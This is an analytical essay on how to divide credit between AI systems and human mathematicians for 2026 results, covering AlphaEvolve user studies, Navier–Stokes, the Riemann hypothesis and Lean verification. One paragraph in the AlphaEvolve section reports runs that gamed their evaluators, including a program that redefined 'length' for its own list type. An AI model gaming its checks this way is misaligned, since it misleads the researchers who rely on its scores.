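*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* looks more closely at what users do. Its researchers, all at Google DeepMind, spent nine months developing a web interface for AlphaEvolve with in-house experts. Then they gave it to 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe for three months. Each had a 45-minute introduction and could then work on any problem. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks, and analyzed their messages and experiment records.

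The 11 mathematicians started more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each, and rarely ran just one for a given problem. A typical user began with a rough description, had an AI assistant write the starting program and the evaluator, and tested them. The user then tried short runs, changing the setup repeatedly before starting a run of several days. The study calls this "intentmaking", because users worked out what they wanted by seeing what the system did with their first attempts to describe it. In the other half of the work, "sensemaking", users studied charts, pictures and programs to decide whether a result meant anything.

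One exchange shows how much mathematical judgment, as well as knowledge of the search, can go into a score. A mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces) as possible. Counting the hyperplanes gave the search no sign of whether it was getting closer. The mathematician asked about partial credit, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a penalty for each missed edge, set high enough that complete solutions would still rank first.

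Users also had to catch cheating. One program defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. The interface included an AI critic that looked for known loopholes before a run, but new ones still appeared. Several runs that seemed to be going well turned out to be exploiting the evaluator.

Experts spent the "many months" refining goals during the in-house phase, when users were still learning which kinds of problem statement worked. For example, they found that for kissing numbers, a time-limited search, as in search mode, worked better than asking for the points directly. The developers put such lessons into the assistant's instructions, so the outside mathematicians got them automatically. Someone who counted only what those mathematicians typed would miss this work and credit it to the software.

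The study is good evidence that setting up a search is iterative. It can't show how much each kind of input improved the results, because it had no comparison group and no runs without the input. The participants also had no strict limits on computing and could ask the developers for help, which most users of such systems cannot do. Free computing probably encouraged them to run more experiments, so 200 each may not be typical.

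### Logging an intervention and removing it

Human input has to be recorded before anyone can judge it. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose recording it on "human-AI interaction cards", and they have published the prompts and outputs of their own system, Aletheia. They also suggest rating each result on two separate scales, one for autonomy (from mainly human work to essentially autonomous AI work) and one for novelty (from negligible to a landmark breakthrough). Separate scales are sensible because a system can solve a trivial problem entirely by itself.

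A useful log would have an entry for every intervention, with

- the time, the person and their expertise in the subject
- the exact words or code that they added, changed or deleted
- the kind of information it contained, such as a target, a method, a correction or only encouragement
- the source of that information, whether a publication, the person's own work, an earlier run or another AI tool
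- the system's best result before and after.

A log of human contributions should include the work done before the first prompt. Aletheia calculated a family of constants called eigenweights "without any human intervention", using methods from a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who had left the problem open. This is impressive, but people had already defined the constants and worked out some examples. They had also seen models make progress on a special case, which encouraged them to try the general one. The claim of no intervention applies only to what happened after they had stated the problem, and people wrote the final paper from Aletheia's output.

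The next step is to run the system several times with and several times without one of the interventions, keeping the model and budget the same. Suppose a search reaches a certain bound in eight of ten runs with a hint and in two of ten without it. If the hint made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur only about 1% of the time. Such tests can be affordable. The AlphaEvolve run that led to the hypercubes used about $70 worth of model calls, so 20 runs of that size would cost about $1,400, plus the cost of evaluating the programs. A proof on the scale of Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably be much harder to repeat.

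Some interventions can be tested only by replacing them with something else. In the Nikodym problem, researchers could give the system a target that nobody knows to be possible. If that helped just as much, the benefit would have come from asking for a stronger result, and the mathematicians' knowledge of the true bound would deserve less credit. To test expertise in general, researchers could give a non-expert the same system for the same number of hours. The non-expert must not have seen the result, and the model must date from before the result was published.

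*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes two cases that come close to repeating the work without the human. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance to prove the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. The same model later produced a correct proof automatically in Rethlas, a scaffold that alternates between writing a proof and checking it with a program called OSVerify. This suggests that much of the human guidance was finding errors, as Ryu's was. In the other case, GPT-6 Astra failed to prove the Hartshorne conjecture in algebraic geometry, even with an expert's guidance. A team of agents using the same model in a scaffold called Pharos found a proof in 20 hours without human guidance.

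These are selected successes reported by one of the scaffolds' developers, and the guided and automatic attempts did not have matched budgets. The Hartshorne proof was also a new proof of an established result, so the agents were working on a statement known to be true. Some human input also remained, because Rethlas includes written instructions based on mathematicians' habits, such as trying simple examples and looking for counterexamples. But these instructions contain nothing about the particular problem, so the model deserves more credit than it would after an expert's hint.

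### Problems and hints from other people

It would be unfair to deny a model credit merely because a person chose the problem, since human discoverers also get problems and hints from others. Nesterov's question had been open for 42 years when Ryu answered it, and Nathan Reading had asked about large hypercubes in a doctoral thesis long before AlphaEvolve existed. Tao thanks Will Sawin for a simplification of the main proof, but people still credit Tao with the theorem.

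But mathematicians do take help into account. A student who solves a problem after a supervisor has explained the main idea gets less credit than one who was given only the problem. The same standard can apply to a model. The hint about Nikodym sets revealed the size of the answer but not the construction, so AlphaEvolve still deserves credit for finding the construction. If the prompt had described the construction, the achievement would have been mostly programming. AlphaEvolve did that kind of work in another experiment, where the mathematicians gave it hints from a paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction in code.

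The comparison with a student is imperfect, because a good student may object that the question is badly posed. In the hypercube search, a person in AlphaEvolve's position might have pointed out that the binary rule was excellent for powers of 2 and that the score did not reflect this.

People can also take hints from the model. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, and his colleagues were studying ways of placing spheres inside certain geometric spaces, and used two systems built on Google's Gemini to prove a simple case. The proof was so clear that it showed them how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument, and the AI filled in the details. "Who is that idea due to?" Vakil asked Quanta Magazine. He first said that he would have found the proof given enough time, then that he wasn't sure. A rerun could test whether the model would reach the general case without the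 mathematicians' sketch. Testing whether mathematicians would reach it without the model's proof would need a different group, because Vakil's has already seen that proof.

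## Assigning credit for major mathematical results of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science, in very different ways. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations for less than four days, while Levent Alpöge worked on number theory with Claude for months before they proved the Riemann hypothesis.

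The earlier questions about the model, the loop, the attempts, the verifier and the people apply to all these results. Famous problems also raise the question of where the ideas came from. A model can get an idea from a published paper, a hint in its prompt, or possibly the private drafts of someone who used another of the company's products.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. If *u* is a fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force, the equations are

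∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f* and ∇ · *u* = 0.

The first equation applies Newton's law of motion to the fluid, and the second means the fluid does not compress. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the velocity grows without limit in finite time. Mathematicians can solve it by proving that this never happens without an outside force, or by finding a smooth force that makes it happen.

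On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that singularities can form. The proof uses a smooth force, so it meets the terms of the problem, but it does not show that singularities can form without a force. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists a readable but incomplete proof of that stronger statement, released on 20 November.

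OpenAI used an unreleased model. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents ran at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages, wrote about 130 billion tokens and reached the result in 88 hours. That is about 56 times as many tokens as Nvidia's system used at the 2026 olympiad. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. To measure how much the search added, rather than just its size, OpenAI would have to give a single agent the same model and number of tokens.

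OpenAI also tried the model on all the other open Millennium problems and a few more, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The company announced a solution to one of the six Millennium problems then open.

A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. This makes the theorem secure, but the written argument is less certain. In a paper that Torres summarizes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Anyone comparing OpenAI's ideas with those of other mathematicians therefore has to choose which proof to use.

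### Where the Navier–Stokes ideas came from

OpenAI's proof came at the end of a line of work that mathematicians had started years earlier:

1. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to construct flows that break down under an outside force. Their forces were rough, whereas the Millennium problem requires a smooth one.
2. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, extended the method to smooth forces. They worked privately for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and other models. On 15 August they obtained breakdown for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.
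3. They also believed they had a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity.
4. OpenAI's system proved breakdown for the full Navier–Stokes equations on 5 September.

Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, not to himself, Alpöge or any language model. He says progress was slow for most of the year, until the breakthrough in August. That breakthrough may have come from better models or from the groundwork of the earlier months.

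Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, so the model's own contribution was probably the step from their results to full viscosity. This was still a major achievement, and Córdoba said, "We're a little bit in shock."

Buckmaster has questioned whether his and Alpöge's unpublished work influenced OpenAI, though he stops short of accusing the company of using it. The two sides disagree on several points:

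| | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the work | OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about his progress had reached the company | Researchers began on 1 September, after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved |
| Private drafts | He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and he got no answer when he asked about training | Its researchers and agents did not see the work before publication |
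| Method | Almost nobody else he knew of was trying the route through a smooth force | The approaches "appear to be different", according to chief executive Sam Altman |
| Authorship | OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge out because he works at Anthropic | Bubeck denies trying to remove credit for Alpöge's own work, and says his job complicated authorship of OpenAI's separate proof |

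The similarity in method is weak evidence that private drafts reached the model. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already introduced the approach, and the official problem allows a smooth force. With 10,000 agents, it would be surprising if none had tried a known approach. Altman's comment about different approaches fits the Euler equations better. OpenAI says it solved those without any outside force, by a method Bubeck called totally different.

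On 8 September OpenAI said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. By 12 September it had reported that an investigation found their Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but not most of the year-long project. The Pioneer notes that OpenAI has published neither the materials behind the investigation nor the full logs of its agents, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

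Both sides agree that news of other people's progress prompted the effort. Even a rumor that a problem has been solved is useful information, much as AlphaEvolve did better on Nikodym sets once it was given the bound that was possible. The rumor could have influenced which problems OpenAI spent millions of dollars on even if it revealed no method.

There is also some doubt about how much people guided the run. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had simply been given the problem statement. He says he learned during their calls that a whole team had been involved, that the work began with the unforced problem, and that the team had first given the model easier problems, including Euler. If this is right, people prepared the model through a series of problems, and that preparation may have mattered as much as any single hint.

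The paper's title page lists "OPENAI" as the only author, as an anonymous Belgian researcher observes in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). A reader cannot tell from this who proposed the strategy or what the company's researchers and the agents each did.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 722 papers on 372 open problems. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

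These results make a stronger case for crediting the model than the Navier–Stokes result does. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes run used at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

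Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are the easiest kind of result to find by searching through many candidates. Most of the others are general proofs. OpenAI's announcement links to the Navier–Stokes announcement where it mentions the model, so the two releases apparently used the same model. If so, the model could solve many open problems without thousands of agents, although this does not show that it could have solved Navier–Stokes without them.

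A single prompt limits what people contributed during the run, but not the number of attempts. An agent can try dozens of approaches within three hours, and OpenAI could have sent the same prompt more than once. It published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of the attempts.

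OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model had tried, which it had not done for the ten solutions it published in August. The model tried about 4,000 problems and produced a result on 9.3% of them and a full solution on about 5.9%. OpenAI's three-hour average covers only the successes, and the failures could have used more computing or less. If they used the same amount per problem, the whole effort took about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 32 hours per result instead of three. By the estimate above, each result would have cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

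The checking was also uneven. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without claiming to understand them. This check rules out broken proofs, but it doesn't show that the formal statements match the original problems.

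Some of the results also depend on one another. A 62-page proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either would undermine the proof, even if its own steps are correct.

The release included one spectacular exception to the single-prompt procedure, a result about the Riemann zeta function. For complex numbers *s* whose real part is above 1, the function is

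ζ(*s*) = 1/1*ˢ* + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of *s*. Its important zeros all lie in the strip where the real part of *s* is between 0 and 1. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at its edges.

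This result has a complete Lean proof, and the statement it proves is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of ζ. OpenAI says the result did not come from its usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. A claim that the October results came from one prompt to one agent is therefore least reliable for this result, the most impressive of them.

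### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false". There are 2*ⁿ* ways to set the variables. Algorithms faster than trying them all already existed, but they still took exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm must take exponential time, meaning that for some fixed δ > 0, none can solve all instances in fewer than about 2^(δ*n*) steps.

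OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October 2026, with a Lean proof. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables, so the algorithm is eventually faster than 2^(δ*n*) for every δ > 0. Such an algorithm can still take more than polynomial time, so the refutation leaves the P versus NP problem open. An exponent of √*n*, for example, would give 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

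Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This is the strongest claim of autonomy among the four cases, but it covers only the core algorithm. People posed the hypothesis and trained the model. Readers also cannot tell from the phrase "no human input" how many runs failed or what software surrounded the successful one. To test the claim, outsiders would need the original prompt and a record of the other runs.

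Claude found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so it cannot have learned the algorithm from OpenAI's paper. If the two discoveries were independent, neither company's model was necessary for refuting the hypothesis, and each model deserves less credit, as with the gloves in Shapley's example. Independence would also make it less likely that a special feature of either company's scaffold was responsible. The things both efforts had in common, such as a very strong model and the same published literature, would be a better explanation.

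Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Unlike the models, they had the advantage of already knowing that the hypothesis was false.

### Who supplied the ideas for the Riemann proof

Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros of ζ lie in the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2. Ignoring smaller factors, this implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(1/2), compared with about *x*^(7/8) under the October result. For *x* = 10¹⁶, the maximum error falls from about 100 trillion to about 100 million.

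The result Alpöge announced on 20 November came about very differently from OpenAI's October results. He had planned to work on this problem since his student days, and he steered Claude for months. He has described in some detail who contributed what.

The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Suppose an equation has *N* solutions. Stepanov's method constructs a nonzero polynomial of degree *D* that has a root of multiplicity *m* at every solution, in the way that (*x* − 3)² has a double root at 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counted with multiplicity, so

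*Nm* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

High multiplicity gives a strong bound. Mathematicians usually detect a multiple root by checking that derivatives vanish there too, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method does not carry over directly to the primes.

By Alpöge's account, the work divided roughly as follows:

- Alpöge chose the line of attack, which was to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" problem. He also guided the search to the right setting for the real problem.
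- The toy problem led the two of them to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift plays the role of one unit of multiplicity.
- Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over prime powers up to *X*, its answer was √*X*, or a million lifts when *X* is a trillion. Alpöge picks this out as the line that will astonish other mathematicians.
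- Claude supplied much of the technical work on these symmetric functions, an area in which Alpöge says he has little mastery.

McBurnett quotes Alpöge's summary of the last stage: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

This is unusually generous and specific, but the record behind it is not independent. Claude drafted the timeline, and Alpöge warns that in the parts where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a machine-written summary that might make no sense. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude. Saved conversations would settle many of the details, such as which of the two first mentioned theta lifts.

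Some of the ideas in the Riemann proof came from other work. In a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge praises OpenAI for releasing an argument about Siegel zeros, a type of zero that the October result excluded, and says he immediately recognized it as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. The first entry in his timeline, a construction based on Stepanov's method, has the same date as OpenAI's October release. He does not say that one led to the other, but a rival company's model may have contributed to the proof.

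Nobody knows whether Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge, or whether another expert working with Claude would have found it. Alpöge says he could not have carried out the later part alone, so the proof probably needed both of them, in which case there is no correct percentage of credit for either.

### What the Lean check established

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day of the release:

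1. **Is the formal statement right?** The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Alpöge had not written his own version.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. A changed definition hidden somewhere in 17 million lines could otherwise have made the theorem trivial.
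4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own checker and several others accepted it. Two of these, called con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The fourth check used an export that contained the proof but no runnable code, so nothing malicious in Alpöge's files could have interfered with the check.

Two mathematicians also published their own detailed checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on computers at the University of Waterloo and got the same result. Both used Claude Code to run their checks, but the results came from ordinary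 checking programs that contain no language model and that anyone can run without Claude.

The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed the generalized version for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. The evidence for that claim comes from Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks, since the five theorems they examined include it.

All this settles whether the theorem is true, but not how to assign credit for it. People describing the same files credit the proof differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities write of "Alpöge's proof" and do not mention Claude, Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof", and the title of a philosophical essay on the subject attributes it to AI.

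The check does not explain the proof either. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code to about 300,000 lines, so the length of the original is evidently a poor measure of how much anyone contributed. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

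### The four cases compared

In the table, "not public" means an outsider has reported that the information is missing, and "unclear" means the published accounts described above do not settle the point.

| | Navier–Stokes | October release | Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic) | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased OpenAI model | Apparently the same model | Internal Claude model | Claude, version unclear |
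| Loop | About 10,000 agents exchanging messages; full logs not public | Usually one agent; procedure for the zeta result unclear | Unclear | Alpöge and Claude working together |
| Attempts | 130 billion tokens; other famous problems also tried | About 4,000 problems; runs per problem unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Verifier | Lean, but the formal and written proofs differ | Lean for 42% of results; checks on the rest unclear | Unclear | Lean and several independent checkers |
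| People | A team chose the problems; amount of guidance disputed | Usually one prompt; all but ten prompts not public | None in finding the core algorithm, according to Anthropic | An expert guided the work for months |
| Source of ideas | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method; influence of private drafts disputed | Varies by result; reasoning summaries for only ten | Unclear | Stepanov's method, Alpöge's plan, Claude's suggestions and possibly OpenAI's October work |

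The October release has the best information on failures, and the Riemann proof has the best on who supplied which idea. None of the four includes both a count of all attempts and a full record of how the ideas arose, so each lacks something a reader needs to judge how far the model was responsible.

### Declarations on disclosure

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, Manjul Bhargava and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration about AI in mathematics. According to The Pioneer, they accept that AI may speed up real understanding but warn that competition between companies rewards quick announcements over readable arguments, proper attribution and careful review. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, had already called for disclosure, attribution and independent review.

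Such pressure may have had some effect. OpenAI says it drew on advice from a group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study when it prepared the October release, which came with the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computing used. But OpenAI still chose which ten prompts to publish, and declarations cannot force it to release the rest.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász replies to recent calls to keep AI away from certain problems. He argues that mathematics should serve the public, and that nobody would accept delaying a cancer cure so that researchers could enjoy finding it themselves. He also argues that people took other people's ideas before AI companies did. Sometimes a mathematician forgets a conversation and later "independently" rediscovers what a colleague said, which Juhász compares to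 a model with the conversation in its training data. He does not claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes.

The comparison is fair, but it strengthens the case for keeping records, because a company can search its training data while nobody can search a mathematician's memory for a forgotten conversation. The public-benefit argument supports publishing results quickly, but it is irrelevant to whether a company should also publish its prompts and failures.

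Mathematicians now also use Lean proofs to claim credit. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes them using Lean as a time stamp to show that they have a theorem before they write it up properly. This is sensible protection against a competitor with far more computing power. But a time stamp records who first had a proof, who may not be the person who first had the main idea. In the Navier–Stokes case, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had the main idea first.

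### Subtracting what AI can reproduce

Guo's proposal to subtract what standard AI tools can reproduce also includes rules for disclosing AI use. Authors would state which functions AI performed, such as searching the literature, finding counterexamples or repairing a proof, and would get modest credit for describing failed approaches. The public statement would usually omit the product's name, though a separate record could include exact details of the system.

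Most announcements would be clearer if they described what each AI system did. For Navier–Stokes, this would distinguish the agents that found the argument from the model that formalized it. But leaving out the product name is a mistake when readers want to know what a particular model can do.

The result of the subtraction depends on when it is done. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for a year with the best tools they could get, and OpenAI's unreleased model then went further in 88 hours. Because that model was not a standard tool, their work keeps its full value under Guo's rule. The work might lose most of that value once OpenAI releases the model. It would be fairer to judge the work against the tools available at the time. Even then, somebody would have to try to reproduce each contribution, and one failed attempt by a model would not show that the human part was necessary.

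### Credit for explaining proofs

In a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on what he calls digestion. This includes explaining a proof, refereeing it, and eventually giving the result "its right proof rather than its first proof". He argued that AI has made proofs plentiful, while journals and prizes still operate as if proofs were scarce.

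Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT go further and predict the end of "ownership culture", in which a theorem gives its author a lasting claim to fame. They compare a proof to gold in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it stops working as money. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, but says he held these views before then.

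Separate credit for finding and explaining would suit the Riemann proof, since different people did the two jobs. But Claude helped with both the 300,000-line version and Rubinstein's guide, so credit for each explanation would still have to be divided between people and models. Tao called AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because models dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. For now, people may therefore have a larger share in explaining than in finding, but that could change quickly.

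The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, question whether there is a proof to give credit for. They argue that a proof has to be intelligible and something mathematicians can share, so that a reader can, at least in principle, see why the theorem is true without trusting anyone else. A file that no person can follow gives readers only a reason to trust the programs that accepted it. On this view, Alpöge and Claude established that the Riemann hypothesis is true but have not yet given mathematicians what they want from a proof.

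The distinction is useful, but their definition is too narrow. Mathematicians already accept the four-color theorem, whose proof relies on a computer to check more cases than anyone could check by hand. The Riemann code also allows much more independent checking than most human proofs, because anyone with a large enough computer can run several checkers written by different people.

An argument can be intelligible and still be wrong. On the day Alpöge announced his result, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert in number theory, had been reading it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours of its posting. About 90 people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole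 argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

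## Whether reliance on a scaffold weakens a claim of generalization

A system can make a new and correct discovery even if its language model only reuses what it learned in training. Skeptics argue that AlphaEvolve and similar systems work this way. If the skeptics are right, better results will mostly come from larger searches, and models will stay weak on problems where nobody can build a search around them.

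### The skeptical argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A language model learns from text and code that people have already written, so the changes it proposes are variations on familiar material.
2. The search loop keeps the changes that score well and prompts the model to build on them.
3. Over many rounds, this selection carries the programs away from anything in the training data.
4. The novelty therefore belongs to selection, and the discovery is no evidence that the model generalizes.

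*The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, an essay by a researcher in genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs by mutation and selection), supports the first three steps. The essay says that the model contributes knowledge of how people have tackled the problem, so it can make informed changes instead of random ones. It says that the evolutionary search repeatedly gives the model the best programs so far to improve, sometimes beyond what people know. It also points out that evolutionary algorithms were beating human solutions long before language models existed. The essay does not support the fourth step, because it credits the novelty to the combination of the model and the evolutionary search.

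The organizers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to measure general reasoning, held a similar view in early 2026. Their report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described AI reasoning as limited to what a model's knowledge covers, and attributed recent progress to refinement loops guided by a feedback signal.

### How often the model has to succeed

Selection chooses among candidates but never writes one, so a search can only get as far as the model's useful changes take it. Suppose a record program is *m* improvements away from the starting program, and each attempt at improvement *i* succeeds with probability *q*ᵢ. A loop that keeps every success needs on average

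1/*q*₁ + 1/*q*₂ + … + 1/*q*ₘ

attempts. Without selection, one attempt has to make all the improvements at once. If they are independent, that takes 1/(*q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₘ) attempts on average.

The mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined typically had six improvements. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing the next improvement (an invented figure), the loop would need about 600 attempts to make all six. Search without selection would need a trillion, so selection can greatly reduce the number of attempts. But if the chance fell to one in a million for the last three improvements, because by then the program no longer resembled anything in the training data, the loop would need about three million attempts.

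AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch needed millions. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls this a "remarkable and unexpected improvement", although he is skeptical about much else in the system. To succeed with so few samples, AlphaEvolve's models must have kept making useful changes to programs that nobody had written before.

The third step of the argument also fails on some problems. Gideoni and colleagues tested a method that never favored high-scoring programs during a run, and it beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. Selection among earlier programs can't have produced those results, though the method still needed the evaluator to identify the best program at the end.

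Skeptics can answer that a new program may still be of a familiar kind. In the search for ways to multiply 4×4 matrices, AlphaEvolve's model added random noise and a penalty term to an optimizer. Both are standard in machine learning, even if nobody had combined them in quite that way. The reply to the skeptics therefore assumes that the model was working with programs unlike those it was trained on, while the skeptics assume that familiar techniques were enough for every improvement. Outsiders can't check either assumption without the training data.

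An experiment could still narrow the disagreement. Researchers could give programs from late in successful runs to a strong model, a weak model and the handwritten mutation rules of older genetic programming, then count the improvements each one makes. If the mutation rules did about as well as the strong model, selection would deserve most of the credit. CodeEvolve's small model improved weak programs far more often than strong ones, but that may be because the strongest programs were less familiar or because they had less room for improvement.

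Defenders of the models also compare scaffolds to the tools that people use. The comparison is convincing for general tools, such as a programming language or Lean, but less so for a scaffold written for one problem, because its designers may have put their own understanding of that problem into it. Knowing whether they finished the scaffold before they saw the problem helps in judging this.

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the skeptical argument hardly applies to them. An agent can still try many approaches within one run, but the model itself chooses which to pursue.

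### Three claims about generalization

People who argue about whether AI generalizes often have different claims in mind:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The model generalizes unaided | The same problem with a thinner scaffold |
| The system generalizes to new problems without redesign | New problems with the scaffold fixed |
| The system works only where people build an evaluator | Tasks with no automatic check |

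An "unaided" language model is one whose interface contributes as little as possible, since no model can run without some software.

AlphaEvolve offers little support for the claim about an unaided model, because its developers never tested it without an evaluator. There is better evidence that the system generalizes. Davis notes that FunSearch had succeeded on only four mathematical problems when DeepMind announced it, and that DeepMind could not extend AlphaTensor, its earlier system for matrix multiplication, to other kinds of problem. AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on 13 mathematical problems, as well as on matrix multiplication and three practical problems in Google's computing. One of the practical improvements cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Davis takes this breadth as clear evidence that the method is useful beyond a few chosen cases.

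Davis doubts, however, that the system works equally well without adjustment. AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and DeepMind did not disclose how much experimenting each result required. It described the 13 problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, but not the 37 or more where it didn't. For the kissing number problem, DeepMind reported a result only in 11 dimensions, and Davis asks whether it tried others. The later study of 67 problems by Georgiev, Tao and their co-authors partly addressed this concern by reporting failures too. But the mathematicians still wrote an evaluator for each problem and often adjusted the prompt, so the study did not test a fixed system.

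#### Skills stored in the scaffold

A scaffold can also save programs and notes from earlier problems. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether these help with new problems. In each puzzle, the solver had to work out a rule from a few examples of one colored grid turning into another. All the rules were built from the same 160 basic functions, so a scaffold that stored those functions could in theory have reused them on new puzzles.

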